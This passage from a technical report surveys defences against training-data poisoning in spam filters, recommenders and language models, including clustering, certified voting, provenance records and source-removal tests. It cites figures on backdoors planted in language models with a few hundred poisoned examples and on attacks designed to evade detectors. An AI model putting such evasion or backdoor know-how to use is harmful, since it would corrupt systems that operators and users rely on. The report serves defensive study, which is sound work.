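Very small attacks may still get past it. The clustering method, *k*-means, chooses clusters that keep examples close to their cluster's centre. If *N* legitimate examples form one bell-shaped cloud, cutting the cloud in half may reduce the distances more than separating a few distant examples would. As a rough estimate, *m* poisoned examples get their own cluster only if their distance from the centre of the cloud, in standard deviations, is more than

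√(0.64 × *N* / *m*)

For clustering to separate 10,000 poisoned examples from 100,000 legitimate ones, the poison has to be about 2.5 standard deviations away. With only 50 poisoned examples, the distance rises to about 36, so the poison would probably stay hidden inside one of the larger clusters. Yet the fine-tuning experiments showed that 50 examples can be enough for a backdoor in a dataset of that size. Clustering each supplier's data separately would help if the poison came from one supplier, because 50 poisoned examples among 1,000 from that supplier would only have to be about 3.6 standard deviations away.

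### A claim of provable detection

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) claim to prove mathematically that any effective attack can be detected (*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*). Their test compares a model trained on data known to be clean with one trained on the poisoned version. It uses each model to measure how well an image fits each possible label, and keeps a label if the share of reference examples that fit their own labels no better than this is above a threshold *ε*. If the two models have no kept label in common, the test flags the image as poisoned.

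For clean data, the chance of a wrong flag is at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)², or 9.75% when *ε* is 0.05. An attack counts as effective on an image only if the clean model's label set excludes the attacker's label and the poisoned model's set contains no other label. The two sets then can't overlap, so the test is guaranteed to flag the image. The guarantee doesn't cover an attack that usually changes the model's answer but leaves a second label plausible.

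The proof also assumes that the attacker puts triggers on existing items, so it doesn't cover attacks that add items. Esfandiari and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a sudden increase in the dataset's size would raise suspicion. However, spam filters and recommenders receive new data every day, and attacks on them usually involve adding items.

The method was tested only on images. The figures below are for traffic signs with a small patch as the trigger, and they show the range of results across three thresholds.

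| Images poisoned | Attack success | Poisoned images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 88% | 27–44% | 0–0.16% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 2–14% | 0% |
| 1% | 99.98% | 1–14% | 0% |

The test was weakest when the attacker used little poison, even though the attack already worked most of the time at that level. A low base rate can also make most of the test's flags wrong. If one image in 10,000 is poisoned and the test catches 73% of poisoned images while flagging 0.16% of clean ones, only about 4% of the flagged images are poisoned. These percentages can't be converted into a number of poisoned images, because the researchers chose a new random sample to poison on each pass through the data.

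### Attackers who know the filter

Filters can look much better against old attacks than against new ones. CBS caught 95% of fakes in the *SemanticShield* tests on MovieLens, but Mao and colleagues found that it failed against their attack, with an AUC of at most 0.22. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random real user, so guessing gives 0.5. At 0.22, the detector usually rated fakes as less suspicious than real users. Its scores could still have helped separate the two, since reversing the ranking would give an AUC of at least 0.78, but an operator would have had no reason to reverse it.

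An adaptive attacker designs the poison to evade the filter. *PORE* notes that fake-account detectors rely on statistical differences between fake and real ratings, and that attackers can adjust their ratings to remove them. Koh and Steinhardt tested five filters that each removed the most unusual 5% of examples in every class. The filters stopped all the older attacks they tried, so testing only those would have made the filters look reliable. Their own attacks got through, causing the damage to the Enron spam filter described earlier and raising the error of a film review classifier from 12% to 29% with 3% poison.

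Some of the filters failed because they learned what was normal from data that included the poison, so a tight group of poisoned emails looked normal. Measuring distance only to trusted examples, as Paudice and colleagues did, keeps poisoned emails from making each other look normal, but it doesn't stop an attacker who keeps every example just inside the filter's limits.

Some evidence suggests that staying inside the limits makes each poisoned example less effective. The random label changes on Spambase were harder to filter than the optimised attack, but they did less damage when there was no filter. Mao and colleagues also made their fake accounts less alike by letting only some of them use both the trigger item and the target. With ten fake accounts, cutting the number that used both from ten to three lowered a simple detector's AUC from 0.72 to 0.61 and the hit ratio from 0.74% to 0.40%.

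However, the attack's strength and its detectability didn't always fall together. When half of the ten accounts used both items, the hit ratio fell but the detector did as well as before. With five accounts, making them less alike lowered the AUC without lowering the hit ratio, although the results varied too much between runs to prove that hiding didn't weaken the attack. Koh and Steinhardt proved that grouping poisoned examples together doesn't weaken an attack on two common types of classifier. Copies of just two poisoned examples can make any change that many different ones can make within fixed limits, and the attacker needs no more examples in total.

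The cost of disguising fake accounts also depends on how the model learns. The shop in the earlier example counts the users that two items share. If a filter forced each fake account to use nine popular items instead of one, the target would still gain just as much from each account. But if the shop counted only purchases, the eight extra items, at $20 each, would raise the cost of 23 accounts from about $590 to about $4,270. Filters are therefore more useful when normal behaviour is expensive to imitate.

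Recent attacks aim to lose even less effectiveness when they hide. Qiao, Chen and Yuan (2025) claim in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* that their attack is both effective and realistic, which they say most earlier attacks couldn't be. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) use a central program to direct a group of AI agents that change roles during the attack. They report that this attack promotes items better than earlier ones with the same budget and also weakens typical detectors. SemanticShield caught at least 96% of fakes from two attacks it hadn't trained on, but neither attack was designed to get past it.

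An operator can measure how much protection a filter adds by giving a test attacker full knowledge of it and counting the accounts or examples needed to cause the same harm with and without it. If the number rises from 23 to 60, the attacker needs about 2.6 times as many. If it stays at 23, the filter adds no protection against an informed attacker, even if it catches 99% of the fakes in older attacks.

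## Training so that a few bad examples cannot change the output

Some poisoned data will get past any screening, so operators can also limit the damage by changing how the model trains. A few training methods offer certified robustness, a proof that an output cannot change while the number of poisoned examples stays below a stated limit. The proof covers every attack within that limit, including ones not yet invented, and holds even if the attacker knows the defence.

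### A limit for every learner

Kearns and Li (1993) proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that no learner can guarantee an error rate below *ε* if an attacker controls *ε* / (1 + *ε*) or more of its examples. Guaranteeing 90% accuracy (*ε* = 0.1) therefore requires the attacker's share to stay below 9.1%.

The proof describes two situations in which the filter receives the same training data. In the first, 100 of every 1,000 genuine spam messages are payment reminders, and 100 of every 1,000 legitimate messages are event invitations. The attacker adds 100 invitations labelled spam and 100 reminders labelled legitimate. In the second, the invitations are spam and the reminders are legitimate, and the attacker adds 100 invitations labelled legitimate and 100 reminders labelled spam. Because the filter cannot tell the two situations apart, in at least one of them it misclassifies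 10% of the spam or 10% of the legitimate messages. In both, the attacker supplies 100 of the 1,100 examples with each label, or 9.1%.

Collecting more data doesn't raise this limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that the number of examples needed also grows steeply just below it. Close to the limit, halving the remaining distance requires about four times as many examples.

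The limit is much stricter for systems that learn from only one kind of example, such as a filter trained only on reported spam. Suppose a message is spam if it has all of certain features, chosen from a list of 50. A filter trained only on spam can be guaranteed to reach 90% accuracy only if less than about 0.2% of its training examples are malicious.

These limits are for worst cases in which the attacker can corrupt examples with either label, and real data may be easier to learn from. Still, SpamBayes did far worse than the limits require. At 1% malicious data, the general limit rules out only error rates of about 1% or less, but the word-list attack caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of ham.

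### Voting by separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the effect of each bad example by training separate models on different parts of the data and having them vote on each new message. A hash function, which turns any piece of data into a number, assigns each training example to one of, say, 100 parts. An added example lands in only one part, so it can change at most one model's vote.

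If the winning label has *n*<sub>1</sub> votes and the runner-up has *n*<sub>2</sub>, the result survives any

⌊(*n*<sub>1</sub> − *n*<sub>2</sub> − *t*) / 2⌋

insertions or deletions. The brackets mean rounding down, and *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose. Levine and Feizi number the labels and let the lower number win ties. The division by two is there because a changed vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the runner-up. A 70 to 30 vote therefore survives any 19 insertions, or 20 if the winner also wins ties. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, and the two versions may land in different parts, so the guarantee covers only 9 alterations, or 10 with the tie.

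The proof requires that the part of the training data an example goes into depend only on the example itself. Otherwise, inserting one example could move other examples into different parts and affect many models. Training must also give the same result every time, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random numbers used in training.

The results show how much this can reduce accuracy. The last column is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images were still correctly classified and certified.

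| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified insertions or deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
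| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The method can guarantee its output against at most half as many poisoned examples as there are parts of the training data. Protecting against a larger attack therefore requires more parts and more models, which leaves each model with less data. On the photograph and traffic-sign datasets, using more parts lowered both the accuracy and the number of poisoned examples the method could guarantee against.

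A variant works much better when attackers can change labels but not examples. Each model learns general features from all the examples without their labels, then uses only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.0% accurate, and half of the test images were certified against 392 changed labels. The variant suits a developer who collects the examples and pays crowd workers to label them, but not a mail filter that trains on messages the attacker wrote.

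### Splitting mail by account

The invented company's attacker can add 600 messages to 10,000 genuine ones. With the training data split into 100 parts, even a unanimous vote is certified against only 49 or 50 insertions. Voting may not help beyond that guarantee. An attacker who gets one word-list message into each part controls 1% of every model's training data, the same share that made SpamBayes practically useless.

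The company could instead assign messages to parts by the account that sent them, so that all of an account's messages go into the same part and each account counts as a single example in the proof. The worksheet's attacker has ten accounts, which could change at most ten votes however many messages they sent, so they could not reverse a 70 to 30 vote. This works only if the company can verify which account sent a message, because sender addresses are easy to forge.

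The disadvantage of splitting by account is that the filter learns less about rare senders. If one supplier's 40 messages all came from the same account, 99 of the 100 models would be trained without them and would have to classify the supplier's next message by the words it shares with other mail. Splitting by message would give about 33 models at least one of the 40, which is still a minority.

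### How PORE certifies recommendations

*PORE* applies voting to recommenders. It works with any existing recommendation algorithm and proceeds in five steps:

1. Pick a random subset of users and train a recommender on their ratings alone.
2. Let this recommender suggest one item to each user in the subset. It makes no suggestions to anyone else.
3. Repeat this many times, 100,000 by default, and count how often each item was suggested to each user.
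4. Recommend the *N* items with the most votes to each user.
5. Calculate the largest number *r* for which at least *r* of those *N* items must stay on the list when an attacker adds up to *e* fake users, whatever they rate.

The 100,000 subsets are a tiny sample of all the possible ones, so PORE's last step uses a cautious estimate of each item's votes to allow for sampling error. The chance that any user's guarantee is wrong is at most 0.1%.

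The method relies on many subsets containing no fake users. With *n* real users and *s* users in each subset, the share of subsets without fakes is approximately

(1 − *s*/*n*)<sup>*e*</sup>

With 1,000 real users and 10 fakes, about 35% of subsets of 100 users contain no fakes, compared with about 82% of subsets of 20. PORE's theorem implies that, when each recommender suggests one item, PORE can certify *r* of *N* items only if the share of subsets without fakes is greater than about *r* / (*N* + 1). For a list of ten, PORE can therefore certify at most three items with subsets of 100 users and nine with subsets of 20.

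The table applies this limit to the subset sizes used on three film-rating datasets. It gives the largest number of fake users that a guarantee could cover under perfect conditions.

| Dataset | Real users | Users per subset | At least 1 of 10 items stays | At least 5 stay | At least 8 stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k | 943 | 200 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 500 | 27 | 9 | 3 |
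| MovieLens-10M | About 70,000 | 5,000 | 32 | 10 | 4 |

The guarantees from real data are weaker because the recommenders don't agree perfectly and the vote estimates are conservative. The estimates are even looser on MovieLens-10M, where there were only 1,000 recommenders. PORE still gave some guarantee on that dataset, while an earlier voting method for classifiers, adapted to recommenders, gave none with even one fake user.

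### Accuracy and computing costs

Voting reduced accuracy on MovieLens only slightly, if at all. With an ordinary item-similarity recommender, users had rated 33.1% of their top ten films on MovieLens-100k, compared with 33.3% with PORE. On MovieLens-1M, the figure fell from 27.0% to 26.3%. With a different algorithm, it rose from 32.4% to 36.3%. These comparisons used subsets of 300 and 1,000 users, sizes at which the limits for keeping one of ten films fall from 10 fake users to 6 and from 27 to 13. PORE reports similar accuracy with other subset sizes, so smaller subsets may not have made the recommendations noticeably worse.

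That may not be true of sparse data. MovieLens users rated more than 100 films each on average, so a few hundred users cover much of the catalogue. In the Amazon Books data described earlier, a random subset of 500 users would contain about 0.18 interactions per book, and most books would have none. Attackers can promote an obscure item in a sparse dataset with little effort, but training on small subsets would also harm recommendations most in such datasets.

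This method takes a lot of computation. On MovieLens-100k, training 100,000 recommenders on 200 users each means processing 20 million user records, about 21,000 times as many as training one recommender on everyone. Operators can train them in parallel, and far fewer are enough for good recommendations, but a tight guarantee requires many. The calculation of the guarantee also assumes that the ratings table is clean, so an operator whose data may already contain fake users can't rely on the result.

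Levine and Feizi's guarantee doesn't have this problem. It covers both insertions and deletions, so it also applies when the training data is already poisoned. If a filter's current vote is 70 to 30 and at most 19 of its training messages are malicious, removing them wouldn't change the result.

### Why the PORE guarantee doesn't stop promotion

A guarantee that eight of ten recommended items will stay on a user's list still allows two to be replaced. Fake accounts could therefore add the same product to everyone's list without breaking the guarantee. Mao and colleagues designed their attack to make this kind of change.

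Certifying all ten places would keep a new item out, but PORE could do that only if more than about 91% of subsets contained no fake users. On MovieLens-100k, one fake user lowers that share to 79%. On MovieLens-1M, one fake user lowers it to 92%, and two lower it to 84%.

PORE therefore protects only against availability attacks. It leaves promotion attacks to future work. Defending against them would require proving an upper limit on how many real users could see the promoted item.

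### Bounding the total damage

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, limit the average damage instead of protecting single outputs. They assume that a fixed filter removes outliers and that the operator then chooses the model with the lowest total loss, a measure of how badly a model fits its training data. Let *ε* be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. For any model *θ*, the trained model's average loss on clean data is then at most

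average loss of *θ* on clean data + *ε* × largest loss of *θ* on any example the filter accepts

The trained model fits the poisoned dataset at least as well as *θ* does, because training picks the best fit. Its total loss on the clean examples also can't exceed its total loss on the whole dataset. Suppose *θ* has an average loss of 0.05 on clean data and a loss of 2 on the worst example the filter accepts. With 3% poison, the trained model's average loss on clean data is at most 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11. For the type of loss used, this also means that at most about 11% of its outputs on clean data are wrong.

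To find the lowest bound, a program repeatedly picks the accepted example that the current model fits worst, then adjusts the model to fit it. The examples it picks also form a strong attack, so the operator gets both an upper bound on the damage and a realistic estimate of it.

On images of handwritten ones and sevens, the bound on error was 7% with 30% poison, and no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried caused more than 4%. The result was much worse on text, where 3% poison, or 750 fake film reviews, raised a review classifier's error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true average of each class. The reviews contained 89,527 different words, many of them irrelevant to the verdict, so the attacker had many ways to build harmful reviews that looked normal.

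Like the filters described earlier, this one was much weaker when it learned from poisoned data. When it estimated the class averages from data that was 30% poison, the error on the digits reached 40%. It still protected the digits when up to 5% of the data was poison.

The bound is approximate. It assumes the dataset is large enough for training and test results to agree, and that the filter doesn't remove important clean examples. It doesn't apply to neural networks, because training them may not find the best fit. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing filters during design, since it requires clean data that an operator wouldn't have once the system is running.

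### Robust training without a proof

Other methods make recommenders harder to manipulate without proving how much harder. In adversarial training, a program slightly changes the users' and items' vectors at each step, in the direction that most increases the model's errors. The model then learns to recommend well despite the change. If an item's score exceeds its rival's by *m* and their vectors are a distance *d* apart, any change to the user's vector smaller than *m*/*d* leaves their order the same. With a lead of 0.3 and a distance of 1.2, that limit is 0.25. The limit doesn't show how many fake accounts it takes to move the vector that far.

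Adversarial training can also make recommendations worse. *Improving the Shortest Plank (2024)* points out that an attack may affect only a minority of users, while the usual method protects every user against the worst case. It argues for giving stronger protection to users who are more vulnerable and leaving other users' recommendations alone.

Trim learning, which PORE lists among the defences without a proof, leaves out the ratings that the model fits worst and trains again. It works best when fake ratings are extreme. Suppose a product has 40 genuine ratings:

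| Stars | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine ratings | 4 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 4 |

Suppose a product has 40 honest ratings averaging 3.0, including four one-star and four five-star ratings. Ten fake five-star ratings raise the average to 3.4. Trimming the ten ratings furthest from 3.4 removes all four one-star ratings and six of the fourteen five-star ones, which leaves the average at 3.4. Trimming fails here because the fake ratings are no more extreme than many honest ones, so it removes honest low ratings along with some of the fakes. The median would have stayed at three stars, but many products have the same median, so a recommender couldn't rank them by it.

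### Certificates for ordinary training

Recent methods try to certify a single model, which would avoid the accuracy loss from splitting the data. *Abstract Gradient Training (2025)* assumes an attacker who knows the model's design, starting values, data and training settings. It suggests combining its approach with voting.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming (2026)* claims to present the first general method that is both sound and complete for standard training. A sound method certifies only outputs that no attack within the budget could change, and a complete method certifies all such outputs. Voting is sound but incomplete, since a 70 to 30 vote may well survive 25 particular insertions that the formula doesn't cover. The new method is likely to be slow, because mixed-integer programming, an exact form of optimisation, can take a very long time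 on large problems. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences (2026)* addresses backdoors specifically.

### Certified budgets and real attacks

The attack figures below come from the experiments described earlier. The last column shows the best guarantee voting could offer, or the number of models it would need.

| System | Budget of a tested attack | What voting could certify |
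|---|---|---|
| SpamBayes, 10,000 messages | 101 messages | At most 49 or 50, with 100 models |
| Recommender with 943 users | 47 accounts | At most 10 accounts for keeping 1 of 10 items, and nothing against promotion |
| Recommender with 6,040 users | 302 accounts | At most 27 accounts for keeping 1 of 10 items, and nothing against promotion |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned | 50 to 90 examples | 90 examples, with at least 181 models |
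| Language model trained from scratch | 250 documents | 250 documents, with at least 501 models |

The last two rows assume that all the models agree. If they split 70% to 30%, protecting the spam filter against 101 poisoned messages takes about 510 models, each trained on about 20 messages. A word-counting filter trains quickly enough to make this practical, but 20 messages may be too few for useful word counts. For language models, computation is a bigger obstacle, because every answer would require running hundreds of models.

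Voting might stop some backdoors even when the number of poisoned examples is well above its certified budget. If the operator keeps the hash function secret, the attacker can't choose which parts of the training data the poisoned examples go into. A thousand poisoned examples spread over 100 parts would leave about ten in each, fewer than the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor needed, which was at least 50. Operators would have to test this on their own system.

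## Recording provenance and testing each source's effect

Operators need to know which account supplied each example to split mail by account or check linked accounts as a group. A training pipeline can easily lose this information because the model trains only on the text and the label. A provenance record preserves it in metadata that shows who or what supplied an example, when, and what the operator did to it afterwards. With these records, operators can also train the model without one source's examples and see whether it improves.

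### A record for one rating

The table shows a record that a shop might keep for one product rating. All the values are invented.

| Field | Example | Who determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Product 88213-B, five stars | The customer |
| Source | The shop's own website | The shop |
| Account | A-51907 | The shop's server, from the login |
| Time received | 14 September 2026, 09:42:17 | The shop's server |
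| Collection method | Rating form, open only to buyers of the product | The shop |
| Labeller | A-51907, because the star rating is the label | The shop's server |
| Content hash | 7c1e… (64 characters) | Calculated from the content |
| Transformation | 15 September: version 2.3 of a merging script changed the product number to 88213 | The shop |
| Hash after the transformation | e05b… (64 characters) | Calculated from the new content |
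| Grouping codes | Sign-up batch B-0913-22, payment P-3318, network N-0472 | The shop |

The last column matters because operators can only group examples reliably by fields that attackers can't forge. An attacker chooses the star rating but not the account number that the server records. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, make the same distinction for card fraud. A criminal can misreport transactions to a card company but can't change which account the company posts them to. A time or device model that the customer's phone reports is less useful because the attacker can set it to anything.

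If someone steals an account, the record will show the victim as the source. The record is still useful because it groups everything the thief submitted through that account.

Each record in a mail filter's training data needs to identify both the sender's account, if the operator can verify it, and the account of the person who clicked "spam" or "not spam". Without both, the operator can't distinguish false reports about legitimate mail from genuine reports about an attacker's mail.

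The record should also name the script that made each transformation and the script's version. A faulty or tampered script can damage examples from thousands of honest accounts. Grouping the examples by script version would reveal the cause, but grouping them by account would not.

### Hashes, signatures and manifests

SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns any data into a 256-bit code. Changing a rating from five stars to four gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same code. An operator who stores the code when a rating arrives and recalculates it before training can detect any change made in between. The codes for a million ratings take up 32 megabytes.

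A stored code doesn't help if an intruder can change it along with the rating. A digital signature solves this problem. The supplier signs the code with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder can't sign altered data without the private key. A certificate from a trusted authority links the public key to a named person or organisation.

Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, combine these tools in a system called VAMP. They built it at Microsoft by extending a system that authenticates images, videos and audio. It works as follows:

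1. The creator of a dataset calculates its hash, or one hash for each chunk if the dataset is large.
2. The creator writes a manifest, a file with the hashes, an identifier, the dataset's location and its format. If the dataset derives from another one, the manifest points back to that dataset's manifest.
3. The creator signs the manifest and stores it inside the dataset, next to it, or in an online service. The service also writes the manifest or its hash to a ledger that nobody can alter afterwards.
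4. Before training, the developer's program checks the signature and recalculates the hashes. Training starts only if they match.
5. The developer makes a manifest for the finished model that points back to the data behind it.

The developer also checks manifests for the training software, since an attacker could alter the software instead of the data. The ledger preserves the order in which manifests arrived. This helps establish timing because the date on a signature comes from the signer's own clock, which a dishonest signer can set wrong.

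VAMP protects data from people who alter it after its creator has signed it, such as a dishonest employee or someone who intercepts a download. Stokes and colleagues assume that the computers, the ledger and the certificate authorities are secure. They describe a design and don't report any experiments with attacks.

Stokes and colleagues write that the system's integrity is assured if the hashes authenticate the data, software and model, but this is true only of tampering. A signature shows who supplied the data and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the data is true. If a fake account gives a product five stars, the shop's record of that rating will be accurate and every later check will succeed. The same is true of the 600 messages in the worksheet.

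### Guidance, formats and law

The US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK now recommend records of this kind. Their joint guidance, *AI Data Security* (2025), advises organisations to log the path data takes through an AI system in a signed database that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Anyone who revises data should sign the revision and store it as a new entry. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the operator should stop the run and audit the whole database.

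The NSA guidance is voluntary, and it warns that provenance metadata alone can't establish whether content is "true". It also suggests that when there are only a few poisoned examples, adding clean data can outnumber them. That advice is doubtful, because in the backdoor experiments described earlier, a few hundred poisoned examples could work however much clean data surrounded them.

The association MLCommons maintains Croissant, a file format for describing machine learning datasets, and released version 1.1 in January 2026. According to the *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), a publisher can state what a dataset derives from, which process produced it and who was responsible, using a vocabulary from the web standards body W3C. These statements can apply to the whole dataset, one file, one column or a single label.

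Croissant recommends provenance information but doesn't require it. The required fields include the dataset's name, licence, creator and publication date. MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets carry Croissant metadata, and the Open Data Institute reports more than 800,000 on the dataset and model sharing site Hugging Face alone. Neither figure shows how many include provenance. A repository can generate the metadata automatically from a dataset's existing description, which may not mention where the data came from.

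The specification strongly recommends a SHA-256 code for every file in a dataset with numbered versions. It recommends omitting the code for files that still change, because the code would soon be wrong. This could leave the newest data unprotected in systems that receive data every day, such as spam filters and recommenders. Operators can avoid this by following one of the specification's examples, in which the publisher writes each day's data to a new file at the end of the day and doesn't change it again. They should also check that the codes work, because the two SHA-256 values in the specification's opening example have only 32 characters, half the correct length.

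PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used tools for training models, can load Croissant datasets directly. MLCommons lists Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, as an adopter of version 1.1. Croissant makes data easier to trace, but it doesn't test how a source changes the trained model.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk AI systems to track where their data came from as part of data governance. The text, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 10*, covers "data collection processes and the origin of data", the original purpose of collecting any personal data, and preparation steps such as annotation and labelling. It doesn't mention hashes or signatures, or require a separate record for each example.

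These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. National Law Review reports that an amendment, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The stand-alone category includes AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, so a system that ranks job applicants may have to comply, but an ordinary mail filter or shop recommender probably won't.

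### Leaving out one source at a time

To test sources, the operator first chooses a field from the provenance record, such as the account or device. All examples that share one value of that field form a source segment. The method of Baracaldo and colleagues then has four steps:

1. Train a model on all the untrusted data.
2. Train another model without one segment.
3. Compare the two models' accuracy on a trusted set.
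4. If the model without the segment does better, remove the segment permanently. Then test the next one.

RONI applies the same principle to single messages. Testing whole sources can reveal joint effects that RONI misses, and it takes less computation. If the invented company's 10,600 messages came from 500 accounts, testing each account would take about 500 training runs, while testing each message the same way would take 10,600. A filter that only counts words doesn't need retraining, because the operator can subtract a segment's messages from the counts. The same is true of a recommender that counts shared users.

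Like RONI, the method detects only harm that shows up on the trusted set, so it can miss targeted attacks and backdoors. Baracaldo and colleagues designed the 2017 version to defend against attackers who want to reduce a model's overall accuracy.

### Results on simulated devices

Baracaldo and colleagues tested the method on simulated sensors that supplied training data for a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. In one test, ten honest devices and two bad ones supplied artificial data with two features, including 200 poisoned examples. Without a defence, the attack lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The method started to help with 120 trusted examples, and with 280 the model was almost as accurate as one trained only on the honest data.

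They also tested a stronger attack on images of handwritten zeros and fours. With 150 trusted images, the method did nearly as well as perfect filtering, but the training set had only about 120 images. As in the test by Paudice and colleagues described earlier, the operator could have trained on the trusted set alone. That may also be true of the artificial data, because 280 clean examples are a lot for a problem with two features. Baracaldo and colleagues didn't compare their method with a model trained only on trusted data.

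The table shows how the number of examples from each device affected accuracy on the artificial data. With two classes, guessing gives 50%.

| Examples per device | Bad devices | No defence | RONI, calibrated version | Removing sources | Honest data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4% | 73.5% | 80.2% | 87.3% |
| 10 | 40% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 67.2% | 85.3% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
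| 50 | 40% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 73.8% | 92.7% |
| 70 | 10% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% |
| 70 | 40% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 76.0% | 92.9% |

Removing sources helped most when many devices were bad. When only 10% were bad and each device supplied 50 examples, it did worse than no defence, probably because the method removed honest devices by mistake, which loses more data when each device supplies more. This version of the method removes a segment if leaving it out improves results on the trusted set at all, even by chance.

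The size of the failure is uncertain. With 50 examples per device, accuracy after filtering was higher when half the devices were bad (83.3%) than when 40% were (73.8%). A filter shouldn't work better against a larger attack, so the results probably vary a lot between runs, and the loss of 2.4 points may be partly due to chance.

The simulated devices were also easier to judge than real accounts, because bad devices supplied only poisoned examples and honest ones supplied none. A real attacker can mix good and poisoned examples in one account. If the good examples raise accuracy by half a point and the poisoned ones lower it by half a point, removing the account doesn't change accuracy, so the account passes the test.

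### How much improvement should count

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues added a threshold for removing a segment in their follow-up, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (2018). The operator trains the model with and without a random, segment-sized batch from the trusted set, and repeats this to measure how much accuracy changes when the data is harmless. In their experiments, they did this 20 times and removed a segment only if leaving it out improved accuracy by more than the average change plus one standard deviation.

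With 300 trusted examples and 100 from each of ten devices, the calibrated version generally beat RONI and still improved accuracy when seven devices were bad, while the original method stopped helping at five. But the calibrated version needed about 380 trusted examples to filter almost perfectly in the test where the original needed 280.

A threshold that works for ten devices may not work for thousands of accounts. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 16% of harmless segments exceed the average by more than one standard deviation. The table applies this to a platform with 1,000 honest accounts.

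| Threshold above the average | Honest accounts removed |
|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | About 160 |
| 2 standard deviations | About 23 |
| 3 standard deviations | About 1 |

A higher threshold also misses more attackers. Setting a threshold reliably takes more than 20 calibration runs, because 20 runs contain very few extreme values. Operators can reduce the harm from mistakes by testing a flagged account again on a different trusted set before removing its data.

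### Testing without a trusted set

Operators who lack the resources to check any data can still compare sources. They randomly assign half of each segment to training and half to evaluation. When they test a segment, they have to remove it from both the training and evaluation data, or the attacker's examples will be used to measure the attack's effect.

Baracaldo and colleagues demonstrate this with a dataset of single numbers, in which numbers above 0 mostly belong to class 1 and numbers below 0 to class 0. They generated 200 clean examples and added 30 poisoned ones with values of 1 or 10, all falsely labelled class 0. The poison moved the model's boundary from about 0 to 2.84, so the model put the value 1 in class 0. This matched the attacker's false labels, so the evaluation counted these answers as correct.

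Removing the poison from only the training half moved the boundary back to −0.20, close to where it belonged. But the model's predictions no longer matched the false labels left in the evaluation half, so its measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%. Removing the poison from both halves raised measured accuracy to 93%. An operator without provenance records couldn't remove it from both, because nothing would link the attacker's examples in one half to those in the other.

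Two poisoned sources can still protect each other from detection. In the 2018 paper, Baracaldo and colleagues gave device A 40 poisoned examples with the value 5 and device B 40 with the value 2.5, again all labelled as class 0. Removing A from both halves improved the model but lowered its measured accuracy from 89% to 78%, because its predictions now conflicted with B's false labels. An attacker can use the same method to make an honest device's data look harmful.

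In this example, the test could still detect B. Baracaldo and colleagues therefore suggest retesting all the other devices each time one fails. With 1,000 sources and ten removals, this requires about 11,000 tests instead of 1,000. They also suggest starting with the devices whose examples lie closest to the model's boundary, since both tricks rely on such examples.

The method without a trusted set also tolerates less poison. On the handwritten digits, it improved accuracy while less than 25% of the data was poisoned, but at 25% it was no better than no defence. (Elsewhere, the same paper states that it still helps at 25%.)

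### Many accounts with few examples each

In these experiments, a few devices caused all the damage, but a small coordinated attack may spread the damage over many accounts. Suppose that 200 accounts had each supplied one of the 200 poisoned examples in the test with artificial data, and that each was equally responsible for the 20-point loss in accuracy. Removing one account would then improve accuracy by only 0.1 points. In a trusted set of 280 examples, accuracy changes in steps of 0.36 points, so most of these removals would have no measurable effect.

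A larger trusted set doesn't always solve this. In the shop example, it takes 23 fake accounts to put a product on the list of similar items. If the attacker uses exactly 23, removing any one of them takes the product off the list, so the test detects each account. With 24, the product stays on the list whichever account the operator removes, and the test detects none of them. Retesting after each removal doesn't help, because the first round doesn't identify any account to remove.

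Spam filters have the same weakness. In the worksheet, ten accounts send 60 messages each over four weeks. Suppose every message contains the name of a supplier that appears in 40 legitimate messages and no other spam. Using the earlier formula, the name's spam score would change as follows:

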